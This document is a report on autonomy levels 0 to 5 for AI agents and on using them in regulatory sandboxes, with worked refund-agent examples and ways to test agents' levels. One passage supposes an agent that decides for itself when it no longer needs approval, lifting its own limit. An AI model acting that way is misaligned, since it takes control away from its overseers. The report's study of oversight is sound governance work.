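# Autonomy levels 0 to 5 for AI agents and their use in regulatory sandboxes

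## What AI agents, autonomy and regulatory sandboxes are

An autonomy level grades how far an AI agent may act without a person taking part. One such scale runs from 0, where the person does the whole task, to 5, where the agent works alone and the person can only watch it or switch it off. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, with guidance, relief from some rules, or both. Autonomy levels come from engineering and sandboxes from financial regulation, but a regulator can combine them by letting a company run an agent at a stated level, studying the results, and allowing a higher level if the results are good. Utah's medical pilots of 2026 are the main working example.

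An AI agent is software built on one or more AI models that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. Suppose a small firm receives a supplier's invoice that looks too high. If an employee pastes the invoice and the original order into a chatbot, it can point out that the supplier has charged for twelve boxes instead of ten and draft an email. The employee still has to send the email, wait for the reply, correct the ledger and pay. An agent with access to the firm's mailbox, accounts and bank needs only a request to sort the invoice out. It looks up the order, finds the discrepancy, writes to the supplier, reads the reply the next morning, corrects the ledger and pays the lower sum.

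Both products may use the same AI model, but the tools around it differ, and so does how much harm a mistake can do. If a chatbot misreads the order, it produces a wrong sentence, which the employee may notice, whereas an agent may send money to the wrong place. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* similarly distinguishes chatbots, which generate content after a user tells them to, from agents, which act even when their instructions are vague.

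There is no settled definition of an AI agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, which makes agents easier to count. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) requires one or more AI models inside a larger piece of software that acts within some environment. The recent definitions agree that the software acts, which is the part that matters to a regulator.

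Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another program. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. An agent that checks with its user may therefore be checking with other software, so a regulator who wants human control has to require that the user be a person.

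### Autonomy, capability and action space

Autonomy is the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Capability is what the agent can do, as measured by its success on tasks. An agent's action space is the set of tools, data and accounts it can act on. Feng and colleagues discuss action space under the broader term "agency", which covers the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They note that a short list of tools restricts agency.

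They illustrate the difference with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It cannot browse the web and can affect very little, so its action space is tiny. But its autonomy is high, because it may run continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums without supervision. The invoice agent has a wide action space, since it could do a good deal of damage with its mailbox, ledger and bank account. If it had to get the employee's approval before every step, though, its autonomy would be low. A regulator who considered only autonomy would therefore worry more about the calculator agent, even though the invoice agent has more dangerous tools.

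Capability is also distinct from autonomy. A very capable agent can work at a low level of autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, and that developers can change it without changing the model, the tools or the setting. If they are right, a regulator can ask developers to limit an agent's autonomy without having to keep out more capable models.

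Usage records give the claim some support. Anthropic examined sessions of Claude Code, its software-writing agent, which asks users to approve each action unless they turn that setting off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Both groups had the same product, so the difference was in what they chose to allow. Part of the rise may come from people who always wanted fewer prompts and eventually found the setting. Experienced users had moved from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for newcomers.

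In the same records, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly, without jumps at each model release, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic inferred that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. This is probably true, but it is hard to tell from these numbers how much more. METR estimated how long a person would need for the task, while Anthropic measured how long the software ran. METR also tested models where mistakes had no consequences.

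The two properties can't be fully separated, because recognising the right moments to ask is itself a skill. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably detect that a decision depends on the user's preferences and pause. In the Claude Code data, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is encouraging, though Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right points. Developers can design an agent so that it must seek approval before any payment, but they can't as easily ensure that it seeks advice whenever advice is needed.

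### Regulatory sandboxes

The regulatory sandbox began in British finance. After a recommendation from the Government Office for Science, the Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, whether such a scheme was feasible. The FCA responded with *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), which described a "safe space" where businesses could test new products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences".

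A firm that provides financial services without authorisation commits a criminal offence, as Ferguson (2016) explained in a presentation of the FCA's plans. A start-up therefore had to pay for authorisation before it could find out whether any customer wanted its product. The FCA proposed restricted authorisation, which allows a firm only to run its test. The firm has to meet only the requirements that suit a test, and the FCA lifts the restrictions once the firm can meet the full requirements. Firms that already held authorisation worried instead about what the regulator might do to them later. For them the FCA proposed individual guidance, waivers of particular rules, and letters promising no enforcement action over the test. The FCA also hoped to reduce the cost of delay, citing an estimate that regulatory uncertainty lengthens the time to market by about a third and costs about 8% of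 a product's lifetime revenue. That estimate came from research on medical technology, and applying it to finance was a guess by analogy.

The programme opened for applications in June 2016. It supported 50 firms out of 146 applications in its first two rounds, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. Other governments quickly copied it. Nabil (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, cites a World Bank count of 73 sandboxes, running or announced, in 57 jurisdictions by November 2020. He warns against treating that number as a sign of success, since several American states set up financial sandboxes that struggled to attract participants. One of the more active American programmes is for legal services rather than finance. The Utah Supreme Court created it in August 2020 to let firms not owned by lawyers offer certain legal services, and it has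 admitted more than 30 organisations. Interest has since shifted towards AI, and the European Union's AI Act requires each member state to provide at least one AI sandbox.

Nabil also finds that regulators and academics have no agreed definition of a regulatory sandbox. One programme may waive rules while another offers only advice, so a company can tell little from the label alone about what it will receive. In all of these programmes, a regulator supervises closely for a limited period and hopes to learn something about its own rules.

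Software engineers also use the word "sandbox", but for an environment that restricts what an untrusted program may do and which resources it may reach. A clearer name is "isolated test environment", since it is meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems. There, the invoice agent would work on a copy of the mailbox and pay through a dummy bank, so no money would be lost if it paid the wrong account. In a regulatory sandbox, the supplier and the money are real, and any protection comes from the terms of the trial, such as a cap on payments, a person who reviews them, or a duty to compensate anyone who loses out.

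The two arrangements yield different evidence, as *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) explains. A simulated environment allows cheap, repeatable trials at low risk, but its results apply to the real world only if someone has checked that the simulation resembles it. A regulatory sandbox provides supervised experience, a documented process and lessons for the regulator, but by itself it does not validate a product technically or prove that it is safe to deploy. A sensible company would use the simulated environment first and the regulatory sandbox afterwards, and would not offer a pass in one as a substitute for the other.

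The term "sandbox" has been ambiguous since the FCA's 2015 report, which also proposed a "virtual sandbox" where firms would test their products on public or shared data without entering the real market. That is much closer to what engineers mean by a sandbox than to the programme the FCA later ran.

### Granting autonomy by stages

Under the approach this report examines, an agent first receives a level based on its user's role. The regulator then permits the agent to operate up to that level under supervision. An agent's autonomy limit is the highest level at which it may operate in a given setting. If the evidence from the trial is good, the regulator raises the limit and the process repeats.

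The invoice agent's trial might begin with an employee approving every payment before it leaves the bank. After some months with few errors, the agent might pay small invoices alone while the employee checks a sample of them afterwards. Later, the firm might drop the checks for suppliers it knows well. The firm can keep the same model throughout and change only when a person reviews the agent's decisions and how many they review.

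The FCA report already described the first stage of such a trial, using the example of a firm testing software that gives automatic financial advice. The firm would offer the software to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would review each piece of advice after the software issued it but before anyone carried out the transaction. The firm would learn how customers used the service and how the algorithm compared with human judgement. The report did not specify when the advisers could stop reviewing the advice. Under restricted authorisation, restrictions can be lifted once the firm can meet the full requirements, but a firm may meet them with an algorithm that still gives poor advice. Granting autonomy in stages therefore requires a further rule that bases the removal of the human reviewer on the software's own record.

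The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil-society groups, has suggested sandboxes, monitoring and testbeds as a possible first step for policymakers deciding how to govern AI agents.

### Unattended work in late 2026

The question has become pressing because agents now complete work that a person cannot easily watch. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. It estimates that the share of tasks agents finished on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. OpenAI is reporting on its own products and staff, and its researchers may have given agents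 different tasks as the agents improved.

The technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports from the same study that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from half a day earlier in the year. That is about 46 hours of work every 24 hours, which is possible only because the agents run in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen, too many for a person to approve each step.

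Practice varies more outside the AI companies. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a VentureBeat survey of organisations that already deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents said they let agents make some changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The drop may partly reflect who answered, but the figures don't suggest that firms are rushing to remove people. Tata Consultancy Services, an IT company with an interest in the market, asked more than 1,300 executives a stricter question. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports that only 10% of organisations let agents take decisions across several business functions without human approval.

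Larger firms are hesitating, but AI agents are already available to individuals. Kiplinger still calls these early days for adoption, but it lists several new always-on personal agents for professionals and small businesses, including Claude Duet, OpenAI Dots and Meta's Muse. Duet costs $20 a month. The user sets what the agent may do and gets an alert when it needs approval.

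## How a scale from 0 to 5 can be defined

Engineers began grading automation long before AI agents existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a report on operating undersea vehicles remotely. In it, they divided the range from full human control to full computer control into ten levels. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later turned this into a model with types of automation as well as levels, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) lists the steps of a separate ten-level scale from robotics, which runs from manual control through shared control to full automation.

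The best-known scale is for cars. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which revises a standard first issued in 2014 by the engineering body SAE International, defines six levels: no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5).

### What the driving levels fix

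Each number stands for a way of dividing the driving between the driver and the car's software. SAE bases its levels on the dynamic driving task, which is roughly the steering, braking and watching the road that driving requires from moment to moment. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel. At Level 2 the software steers and controls the speed, as in the traffic jam assistant described in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. From Level 3 upwards the software performs the whole driving task while it is switched on.

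The levels also define who takes over when the software cannot continue. SAE International (2016), in an earlier edition, called this the fallback. After a failure, or when the car leaves its intended conditions, either the user or the software must drive on or bring the car to a state of minimal risk, such as a stop at the roadside. A Level 3 system may not be able to do this in every situation, so a person must stay ready to take over. A Level 4 system can do it alone within its intended conditions and needs nobody on standby, as EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* explains. Two cars that drive equally well can therefore belong at different levels if only one needs a person on standby.

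SAE calls the intended conditions the operational design domain. ACT Research's *What is operational design domain* quotes the definition, which covers the specific conditions for which the makers designed a system or one of its features. A Level 4 shuttle might serve a single campus at low speed, while a Level 4 taxi might serve a whole city, so a regulator can learn little from the label "Level 4" without knowing the domain. At Level 5 the restriction disappears, because the software must handle any road and weather that a human driver could manage.

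Two other choices SAE made are useful for agents. It assigns the level to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. It also defines each role by the system's design, regardless of what people do, so someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. SAE leaves out warnings and momentary interventions such as automatic emergency braking because they don't change the driver's role. By the same reasoning, a program that only alerts an employee to a suspicious payment doesn't need an autonomy level.

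Other parts of the driving scale are harder to carry over. All cars do much the same task, but one agent may handle invoices and another may write software, so somebody has to define the task for each product. It is also less obvious what counts as a safe stop. A car can usually pull over, but an agent that halts halfway through correcting a ledger may leave the books worse than if it had never started or had finished.

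### The scales proposed for AI agents

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts the scales for AI by what they grade: how much of the work the agent performs, the role the AI plays towards the user, or the role the user plays towards the AI. This distinction explains most of the differences between their numbers.

"Position: Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades the AI's role. Level 0 involves no AI. At the higher levels, the AI is a tool (1), a consultant that contributes something substantial when called on (2), an equal collaborator (3), an expert that drives the work while the person gives guidance (4), or an autonomous agent (5). The paper is mainly about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and it sets these levels beside separate ones for performance. According to a summary from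 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, greater capability makes new ways of working with AI possible, but people still choose among them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, stayed closest to the driving scale. They graded how much the system does without its principal, the person or group it acts for. At Level 1 it performs a single automated task. At Level 2 it performs several, with the principal ready to take control. At Level 3 it does most of the work but needs input on critical decisions. At Level 4 it does everything in certain circumstances, and at Level 5 it does everything without oversight. The weak point is the word "most" in Level 3. An agent that handles nine trivial steps and leaves the one important decision to a person has done most of the tasks, but it's unclear whether it should count as Level 3.

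*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines its levels by the user's role. The user is an operator at Level 1, a collaborator at Level 2, a consultant at Level 3, an approver at Level 4 and an observer at Level 5. The term "consultant" can be confusing because Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that waits for a person to call on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for a person whom the AI consults while it leads the work.

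*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses two scales. Its six authors all work for the oil company ExxonMobil and wanted a procedure that the company's review teams could apply. The first scale, C1 to C5, rates what a system can do, from recognising patterns to running a whole operation. The second, A1 to A5, rates what the company allows the system to do, which the paper ties to how much accountability the company will accept. The nicknames for the A levels describe the person's involvement: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on, mind off.

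The capability rating sets a ceiling on the permitted level. Reviewers then consider how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it and who would answer for it, and they choose a lower level if the risk is too high. If the risk is unacceptable even at level A1, the team has to redesign the system. One of ExxonMobil's two deployed examples finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its capability rating is C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who deal with about 20,000 written field reports a year. Its rating is C3, but it runs at A2, where it may only advise, because a mistake about equipment already installed in a well is largely irreversible.

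*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) had already proposed separate levels for supervision and for autonomy as a capability. Zheng and colleagues add a rule for getting from one rating to the other. Their permitted levels are in an odd order, because moving up a level can take away an agent's power to act. An A1 agent carries out small tasks on command, but an A2 agent only makes recommendations.

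Suppose an online shop has an agent that pays refunds of up to $200 by itself and needs an employee's approval for larger ones. The table applies each set of published definitions to this agent.

| Scale | Levels | What it grades | Level of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 0–5 | The AI's role towards the user | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 0–5 | Range of tasks done without the principal | 3 or 4 |
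| *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* | 0–5 | When the agent acts alone and who can take over | 3 |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | 1–5 | The user's role | 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, permitted level | 1–5 | Authority and accountability | 3 if the shop can reverse a wrong refund, otherwise 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability level | 1–5 | What the system can do | 3 |

Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions, the agent could be Level 3 or Level 4. It is Level 3 if the shop treats a large refund as a critical decision, and Level 4 if the shop treats it as a circumstance outside the agent's range. If the shop dropped the approval rule, the agent would rise to Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, but its capability rating would stay at 3.

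The ratings of example products differ too. Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that waits for a request, at Level 1, and OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf, at Level 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 at Level 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it can use tools such as a browser, at Level 3. The products differ but are similar enough to suggest that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale runs about a level higher.

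Scales also differ in what they mean by Level 0. Morris and colleagues use it to mean that no AI is involved. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it for a system that acts only as its principal dictates, which is close to Feng and colleagues' Level 1. A law that exempted "Level 0 and Level 1 agents" without defining the levels would therefore exempt different products depending on which scale its drafters had in mind.

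### The working scale

The rest of this report uses a scale consisting of Feng and colleagues' five user roles and a Level 0 at which a person does the task. User roles suit a regulator because a rule can require them. An inspector can check whether an employee has to approve a payment without first assessing how capable the model is. Zheng and colleagues correctly object that the roles provide no way to assess capability or the consequences of a mistake, so a regulator has to assess both separately before choosing a level.

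The shop's refund agent can operate at any of the six levels with the same model and tools: the customer mailbox, the order records, the courier's tracking service and the payment account. A customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived cracked and asks for the money back. A clerk normally handles such requests.

At Level 0 the shop has installed the agent but not switched it on. The clerk reads the email, finds the order, checks the refund policy, decides, makes the payment and writes the reply.

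At Level 1 the clerk is the operator. She decides what to do and in what order, but she can tell the agent to find the order, draft an apology or pay the $60. The agent may suggest the next step, but it doesn't act on the suggestion until she agrees, so the work stops when she is away.

At Level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent proposes a plan for the forty requests that came in overnight, and she edits it. She handles the angry customers and the claims that look dishonest, and leaves the lost parcels to the agent. They work at the same time and can see each other's progress. She can take over any case halfway through, for instance if the agent keeps searching for an order number that doesn't exist.

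At Level 3 she is a consultant. The agent runs the queue and asks her about what it can't find in the records. For example, the owner of the lamp has made three claims this year, so the agent asks whether the shop wants to keep him as a customer or apply the policy strictly. She answers by message. She can pause the agent and ask it to redo something, but Feng and colleagues allow that at this level she may be unable to take over a case or edit the agent's work directly.

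At Level 4 she is an approver. The agent decides about the lamp and pays on its own. It contacts her only when it is stuck, perhaps because the payment account requires a password, or when it reaches an action that the shop has reserved for her, such as a refund above $200. While a Level 3 agent might ask how the shop would like to treat a loyal customer with a doubtful claim, a Level 4 agent has already chosen a partial refund and asks her to approve or reject it.

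At Level 5 she is an observer. The agent pays every refund it thinks justified, whatever the amount. If a payment fails, it tries another route, such as store credit. She can read the log and press an emergency switch that stops all of the agent's work, but she can't correct an individual case through the agent. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make two exceptions, neither of which covers a refund desk: closed environments where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, and work so complex that a person's involvement makes the result worse.

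The customer makes the initial request, so he might be the user on a literal reading of Feng and colleagues' definition. The agent could then satisfy Level 4 by asking him to approve his own refund. A permission therefore has to specify whose involvement counts, and here that has to be someone who works for the shop.

Level 4 also covers a wide range of autonomy. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a month, of which 50 are for more than $200. If the limit is $200, the clerk approves 50 payments. If it is zero, she approves every payment the agent proposes, and if it is $5,000, she might have none to approve. The agent is at Level 4 in all three cases. What it can do without approval therefore depends largely on the list of reserved actions, and a regulator who specified the level but let the company write the list would limit the agent very little.

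The level also doesn't determine how the work is checked afterwards. A manager might check every refund the next morning, a sample of them, or none, and the clerk's role while the agent works would be the same. The level doesn't determine what the agent does when the clerk is away either, and SAE's concept of fallback is useful here. If the agent reaches a $400 claim at 3 a.m. and nobody is there to approve it, a sensible rule is to leave the claim open and unpaid and move on. For a refund, that is a good state of minimal risk, since the customer only waits until morning. An agent that orders urgent medicine would need a person on call, because waiting can be dangerous.

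### Hard cases

Few agents stay at one level throughout a task. While handling a single email, the refund agent may read the order records without asking anyone, consult the clerk about a loyal customer, and request approval for a large payment. SAE rates the feature in use, and a regulator can similarly set a level for each kind of action. If a permission can include only one level, that level should be a maximum, so an agent with a limit of Level 4 may also act at Level 2.

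It also matters who can change an agent's level. On the scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, a Level 3 agent decides when to hand control back to a person. This is fairly safe if the agent does it in time. But an agent that can also decide when it no longer needs approval is already at the higher level, even when it asks for approval, because it can lift the Level 3 limit itself.

People's behaviour can change while the design stays the same. Suppose the clerk gets bored and approves every large refund within a second. By SAE's rule the agent is still at Level 4 and she is still the approver, just as an inattentive driver is still the driver. This rule prevents a company from escaping a duty by neglecting it, but the level on paper may describe a check that no longer takes place. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an open problem at Level 4. By contrast, when many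 of Anthropic's experienced users turned off manual approval in Claude Code, they did raise the level, because that setting changes what the software does.

An approver may also be another AI. Suppose the shop replaces the clerk with a second model to approve refunds above $200. The refund agent remains at Level 4 by Feng and colleagues' definition, even though no person takes part in any refund. The second model may catch some mistakes, especially if it differs from the first, so the shop might be wise to keep it. But it is still an automatic check inside the product, and for a regulator who wants a person involved, the product as a whole is at Level 5. A definition can avoid this loophole by treating all the software as one system and counting only the people outside it.

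A scale also needs a way to assign a level to a group of agents. Feng and colleagues point out that a group of only Level 1 agents would be useless because each would wait for instructions, while a group of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. They expect a mixture, or many Level 2 agents working together, to be more useful. This is advice for engineers and doesn't define a level for the group as a whole.

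The ratings of individual agents are not enough to rate the system they form. Zheng and colleagues rate each specialised agent in ExxonMobil's data system at C3 but the whole system at C4, because the agents pass work from one to the next in pursuit of a larger goal. A coordinating agent turns the request "find and fix data gaps" into a chain in which one agent finds the gap, another works out the cause and a third starts the repair. The engineers' assistant also has several specialised agents and a coordinator, but it stays at C3 because it sends each question to a single specialist.

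Those are capability ratings, but autonomy can be treated in the same way. The shop might have one agent that judges photographs of damaged goods and another that makes payments. The photograph agent may work unattended, at Level 5, but if the clerk approves every payment, the system as a whole is at Level 4. If two agents each wait for their user's approval, but each agent's user is the other agent, the system is at Level 5. The system's level depends on how far a refund can get before a person has to be involved. The highest level among the agents can overstate the system's autonomy, as in the photograph example, and an average would be meaningless.

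### Whether one number is enough

The oldest serious objection to levels of autonomy is in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), which advised the US Department of Defense to abandon them. Its task force had reviewed many studies on levels that the department had funded, and found them unhelpful for designing unmanned vehicles and in some ways harmful. The studies drew designers' attention to the computer instead of how computer and operator work together. They also implied that a vehicle could operate at one level for a whole mission, when it may be at several levels at once because it runs several functions at the same time, some with a person involved and some without.

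The task force wanted designers to divide each mental task explicitly between person and computer. They were to consider this division separately by rank, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, by phase of the mission, and by the trade-offs involved. For instance, software tuned for the best result in familiar situations tends to be brittle in unfamiliar ones. For the shop, this would mean asking what the clerk, her manager and the finance department each need from the agent, and whether the answer changes during the Christmas rush. Anyone designing a refund agent ought to ask these questions, which can't be answered just by knowing that the agent is at Level 4.

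The criticism that autonomy scales neglect the operator is weaker now, since Feng and colleagues define their levels by what the user does. It is still a problem to give a whole mission a single number. The refund agent works at several levels within one email, and a ceiling accommodates this only by ignoring the lower levels.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise the broader difficulty that autonomy is only one of the properties that matter. They also rate agents from 0 to 5 on efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings and how consequential those surroundings are), goal complexity, and generality (the range of fields in which the agent can work). They call the result an agentic profile and give four examples.

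| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude are both at autonomy Level 3, but AlphaGo can only play Go, while Claude can operate a computer. A rule that treated them alike because of their shared level would make no sense. The invoice and calculator examples showed that agents at the same level can differ in action space, and the profiles show that they can also differ in goals and generality.

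The profiles also have problems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide real-world settings into those where an agent affects the world only through people and those where it handles physical objects. A refund agent that moves money directly between accounts fits neither category. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their efficacy ratings as initial guidance that needs refinement, and payments are one area where the guidance needs it.

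More dimensions also make a permission harder to write. Four properties with six grades each give 1,296 possible profiles, and no regulator will draft a rule for every one. An official eventually has to decide whether an agent may pay customers without asking, which is a yes-or-no question about a person's involvement. Zheng and colleagues defend a small number of levels on these grounds. At ExxonMobil, lawyers and risk managers review agents alongside engineers, and they will apply a scheme inconsistently or ignore it if they find it too complicated. Zheng and colleagues also compare agents with employees. A competent accountant may still need a signature for payments above a certain sum, and her employer can change that sum without retesting her skills.

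This has some support outside ExxonMobil. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts Feng and colleagues' user roles in its assessments and cites the driving levels as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice. The evidence is still thin, because ExxonMobil's account comes from the scheme's own designers and rests on two worked examples. They say that different reviewers should reach the same rating for similar systems, but leave measuring how far reviewers agree to future work. Some disagreement seems likely, since the refund agent could easily be rated 3 or 4.

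The Defense Science Board was advising designers, who will probably build a worse system if they work from a single number. A regulator who sets permissions has a narrower job and can write the dimensions that the number leaves out into the terms of the permission, much as SAE pairs a level with an operational design domain. The autonomy certificates proposed by Feng and colleagues would tie a maximum level to a particular model, set of tools and setting. The shop's permission might allow Level 4 only for refunds on lost or damaged goods, up to $200 each, using the four existing tools. A named employee would have to approve anything larger, and larger claims would stay open when nobody was on duty. If the shop later gave the agent access to its supplier accounts, the level would still be 4, but the permission would no longer cover everything the agent could do.

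## How an agent's level is tested, certified and enforced

If a regulator lets the shop's refund agent work at Level 4, with a clerk approving every refund above $200, somebody has to check that the agent waits for that approval, and some mechanism has to hold the money if it doesn't. Evidence about the agent's level can come from its code, from trials with a person standing by, or from records of how people use it. Each measures something slightly different from what the regulator wants to know, so the regulator will usually need more than one.

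### Inspecting the code

The cheapest way to test an agent's level is to read the software around the model without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* on ten applications built with AutoGen, a free toolkit for making agents from language models. An AutoGen setting controls how much a person takes part. With "always", the agent asks for input after every step. With "terminate", it continues until it receives a command to stop, and with "never", it does not wait for human input once it has started.

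Three researchers rated each application low, middle or high on five attributes. The table gives the number of applications with the highest rating, meaning the fewest restrictions, and how well the raters agreed. On the agreement scale, 1 means they always agreed and 0 means they agreed no more often than by chance.

| Attribute | What the raters looked for | Highest rating | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
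| Actions | Whether the agent can run any code it writes | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Whether a container separates the agent from the machine it runs on | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Whether exchanges between agents have a maximum number | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Whether the agent waits for a person | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Whether the application keeps logs or displays its activity | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

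An agent's autonomy level depends on human involvement, while its actions and environment are part of its action space. The raters agreed fairly well about human involvement but poorly about actions, because developers can add their own tools or bring in a second toolkit that the inspector also has to understand. Code inspection is therefore better at estimating how much a person is involved than how much damage the agent could do.

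Even the setting for human involvement can be misleading. An agent set to "always" involve a person may continue after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. In two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one component agent consulted a person, but the ones that did the work did not. An inspector who only searched the code for human involvement would find it in both applications.

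Some limits aren't written in code. If the refund agent's software holds every payment above $200, an inspector can read the rule and be fairly confident of its effect. But if the shop has only instructed the model to "ask about unusual refunds", the inspector can't tell from the instruction which refunds the model will treat as unusual. Cihon and colleagues accept that their method misses behaviour that emerges only when an agent runs. But the method costs little, nothing can go wrong during the inspection, and a regulator could apply it to many products.

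Most developers of the ten applications studied had kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight. Composio, one of the exceptions, consistently overrode a default and let its agents run code outside the protective container. Ten applications are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that a regulator might influence many products by persuading the makers of a few toolkits to choose cautious defaults.

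### Assisted evaluation

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it can't capture the exchanges between user and agent, which determine the user's actual role. They propose an assisted evaluation, in which the agent attempts a set of tasks while a user stands by to help. The user may be a person or, in a simulation, another AI.

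The tester begins by choosing a success threshold, T. In the first round the agent works without help, and if it reaches T on all the main tasks, it counts as Level 5. If it falls short, the user approves or rejects its proposals, as at Level 4. If that isn't enough, the user also answers questions and supplies preferences, as at Level 3. The user's involvement keeps growing until the agent reaches T. The user keeps a log throughout, and the tester reads it afterwards to assign the level.

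Here are invented scores for the refund agent, with T set at 90%. A success means the agent paid the right sum or correctly refused to pay.

| Round | Help from the clerk | Lost parcels | Damaged goods | Doubtful claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 96% | 88% | 61% |
| 2 | Approves or rejects | 97% | 92% | 79% |
| 3 | Also answers questions and gives preferences | 97% | 94% | 91% |

Working alone, the agent reaches 90% only on lost parcels. When the clerk approves or rejects its refunds, it also passes on damaged goods, but it still fails on doubtful claims because it can't work out from a rejection what to offer instead. Once it can ask her how the shop treats customers with several past claims, it passes on everything. The tester rates it Level 3.

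The rating depends heavily on T. The same agent would be Level 4 at 75% and Level 5 at 60%. At 95%, the clerk would have to do part of the work herself, which means Level 2 or lower. The choice of tasks matters just as much. Without the doubtful claims, the agent would have passed in round 2 and been rated Level 4. A regulator should therefore fix both T and the tasks before the test, because a developer who chose them after seeing the scores could obtain almost any level. The regulator should base T on how much harm a mistake can do.

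The method can also require a lot of testing, since an agent has to go through five rounds before a tester can rate it Level 1. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects, then reducing the help if the agent succeeds and increasing it if the agent fails.

An assisted evaluation measures the least help an agent needs to do well, but a permission has to be based on the most autonomy the agent will take, because an agent that needs a person's advice may still act without it. The refund agent was rated Level 3, yet in round 1 it handled every claim alone and got 39% of the doubtful ones wrong. Nothing in the result suggests that it would have waited for the clerk if she had been unavailable.

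A test can also rate an agent too high. Suppose the shop switches to a better model that scores 98% without help, but the payment software still holds every refund until the clerk approves it. If the tester turns off the hold for round 1, the agent is rated Level 5, although it never works without the hold in the shop. If the tester leaves the hold on, no refund goes out in round 1, and the agent is rated Level 4. The tester therefore has to evaluate the product as the shop will use it, including its approval software.

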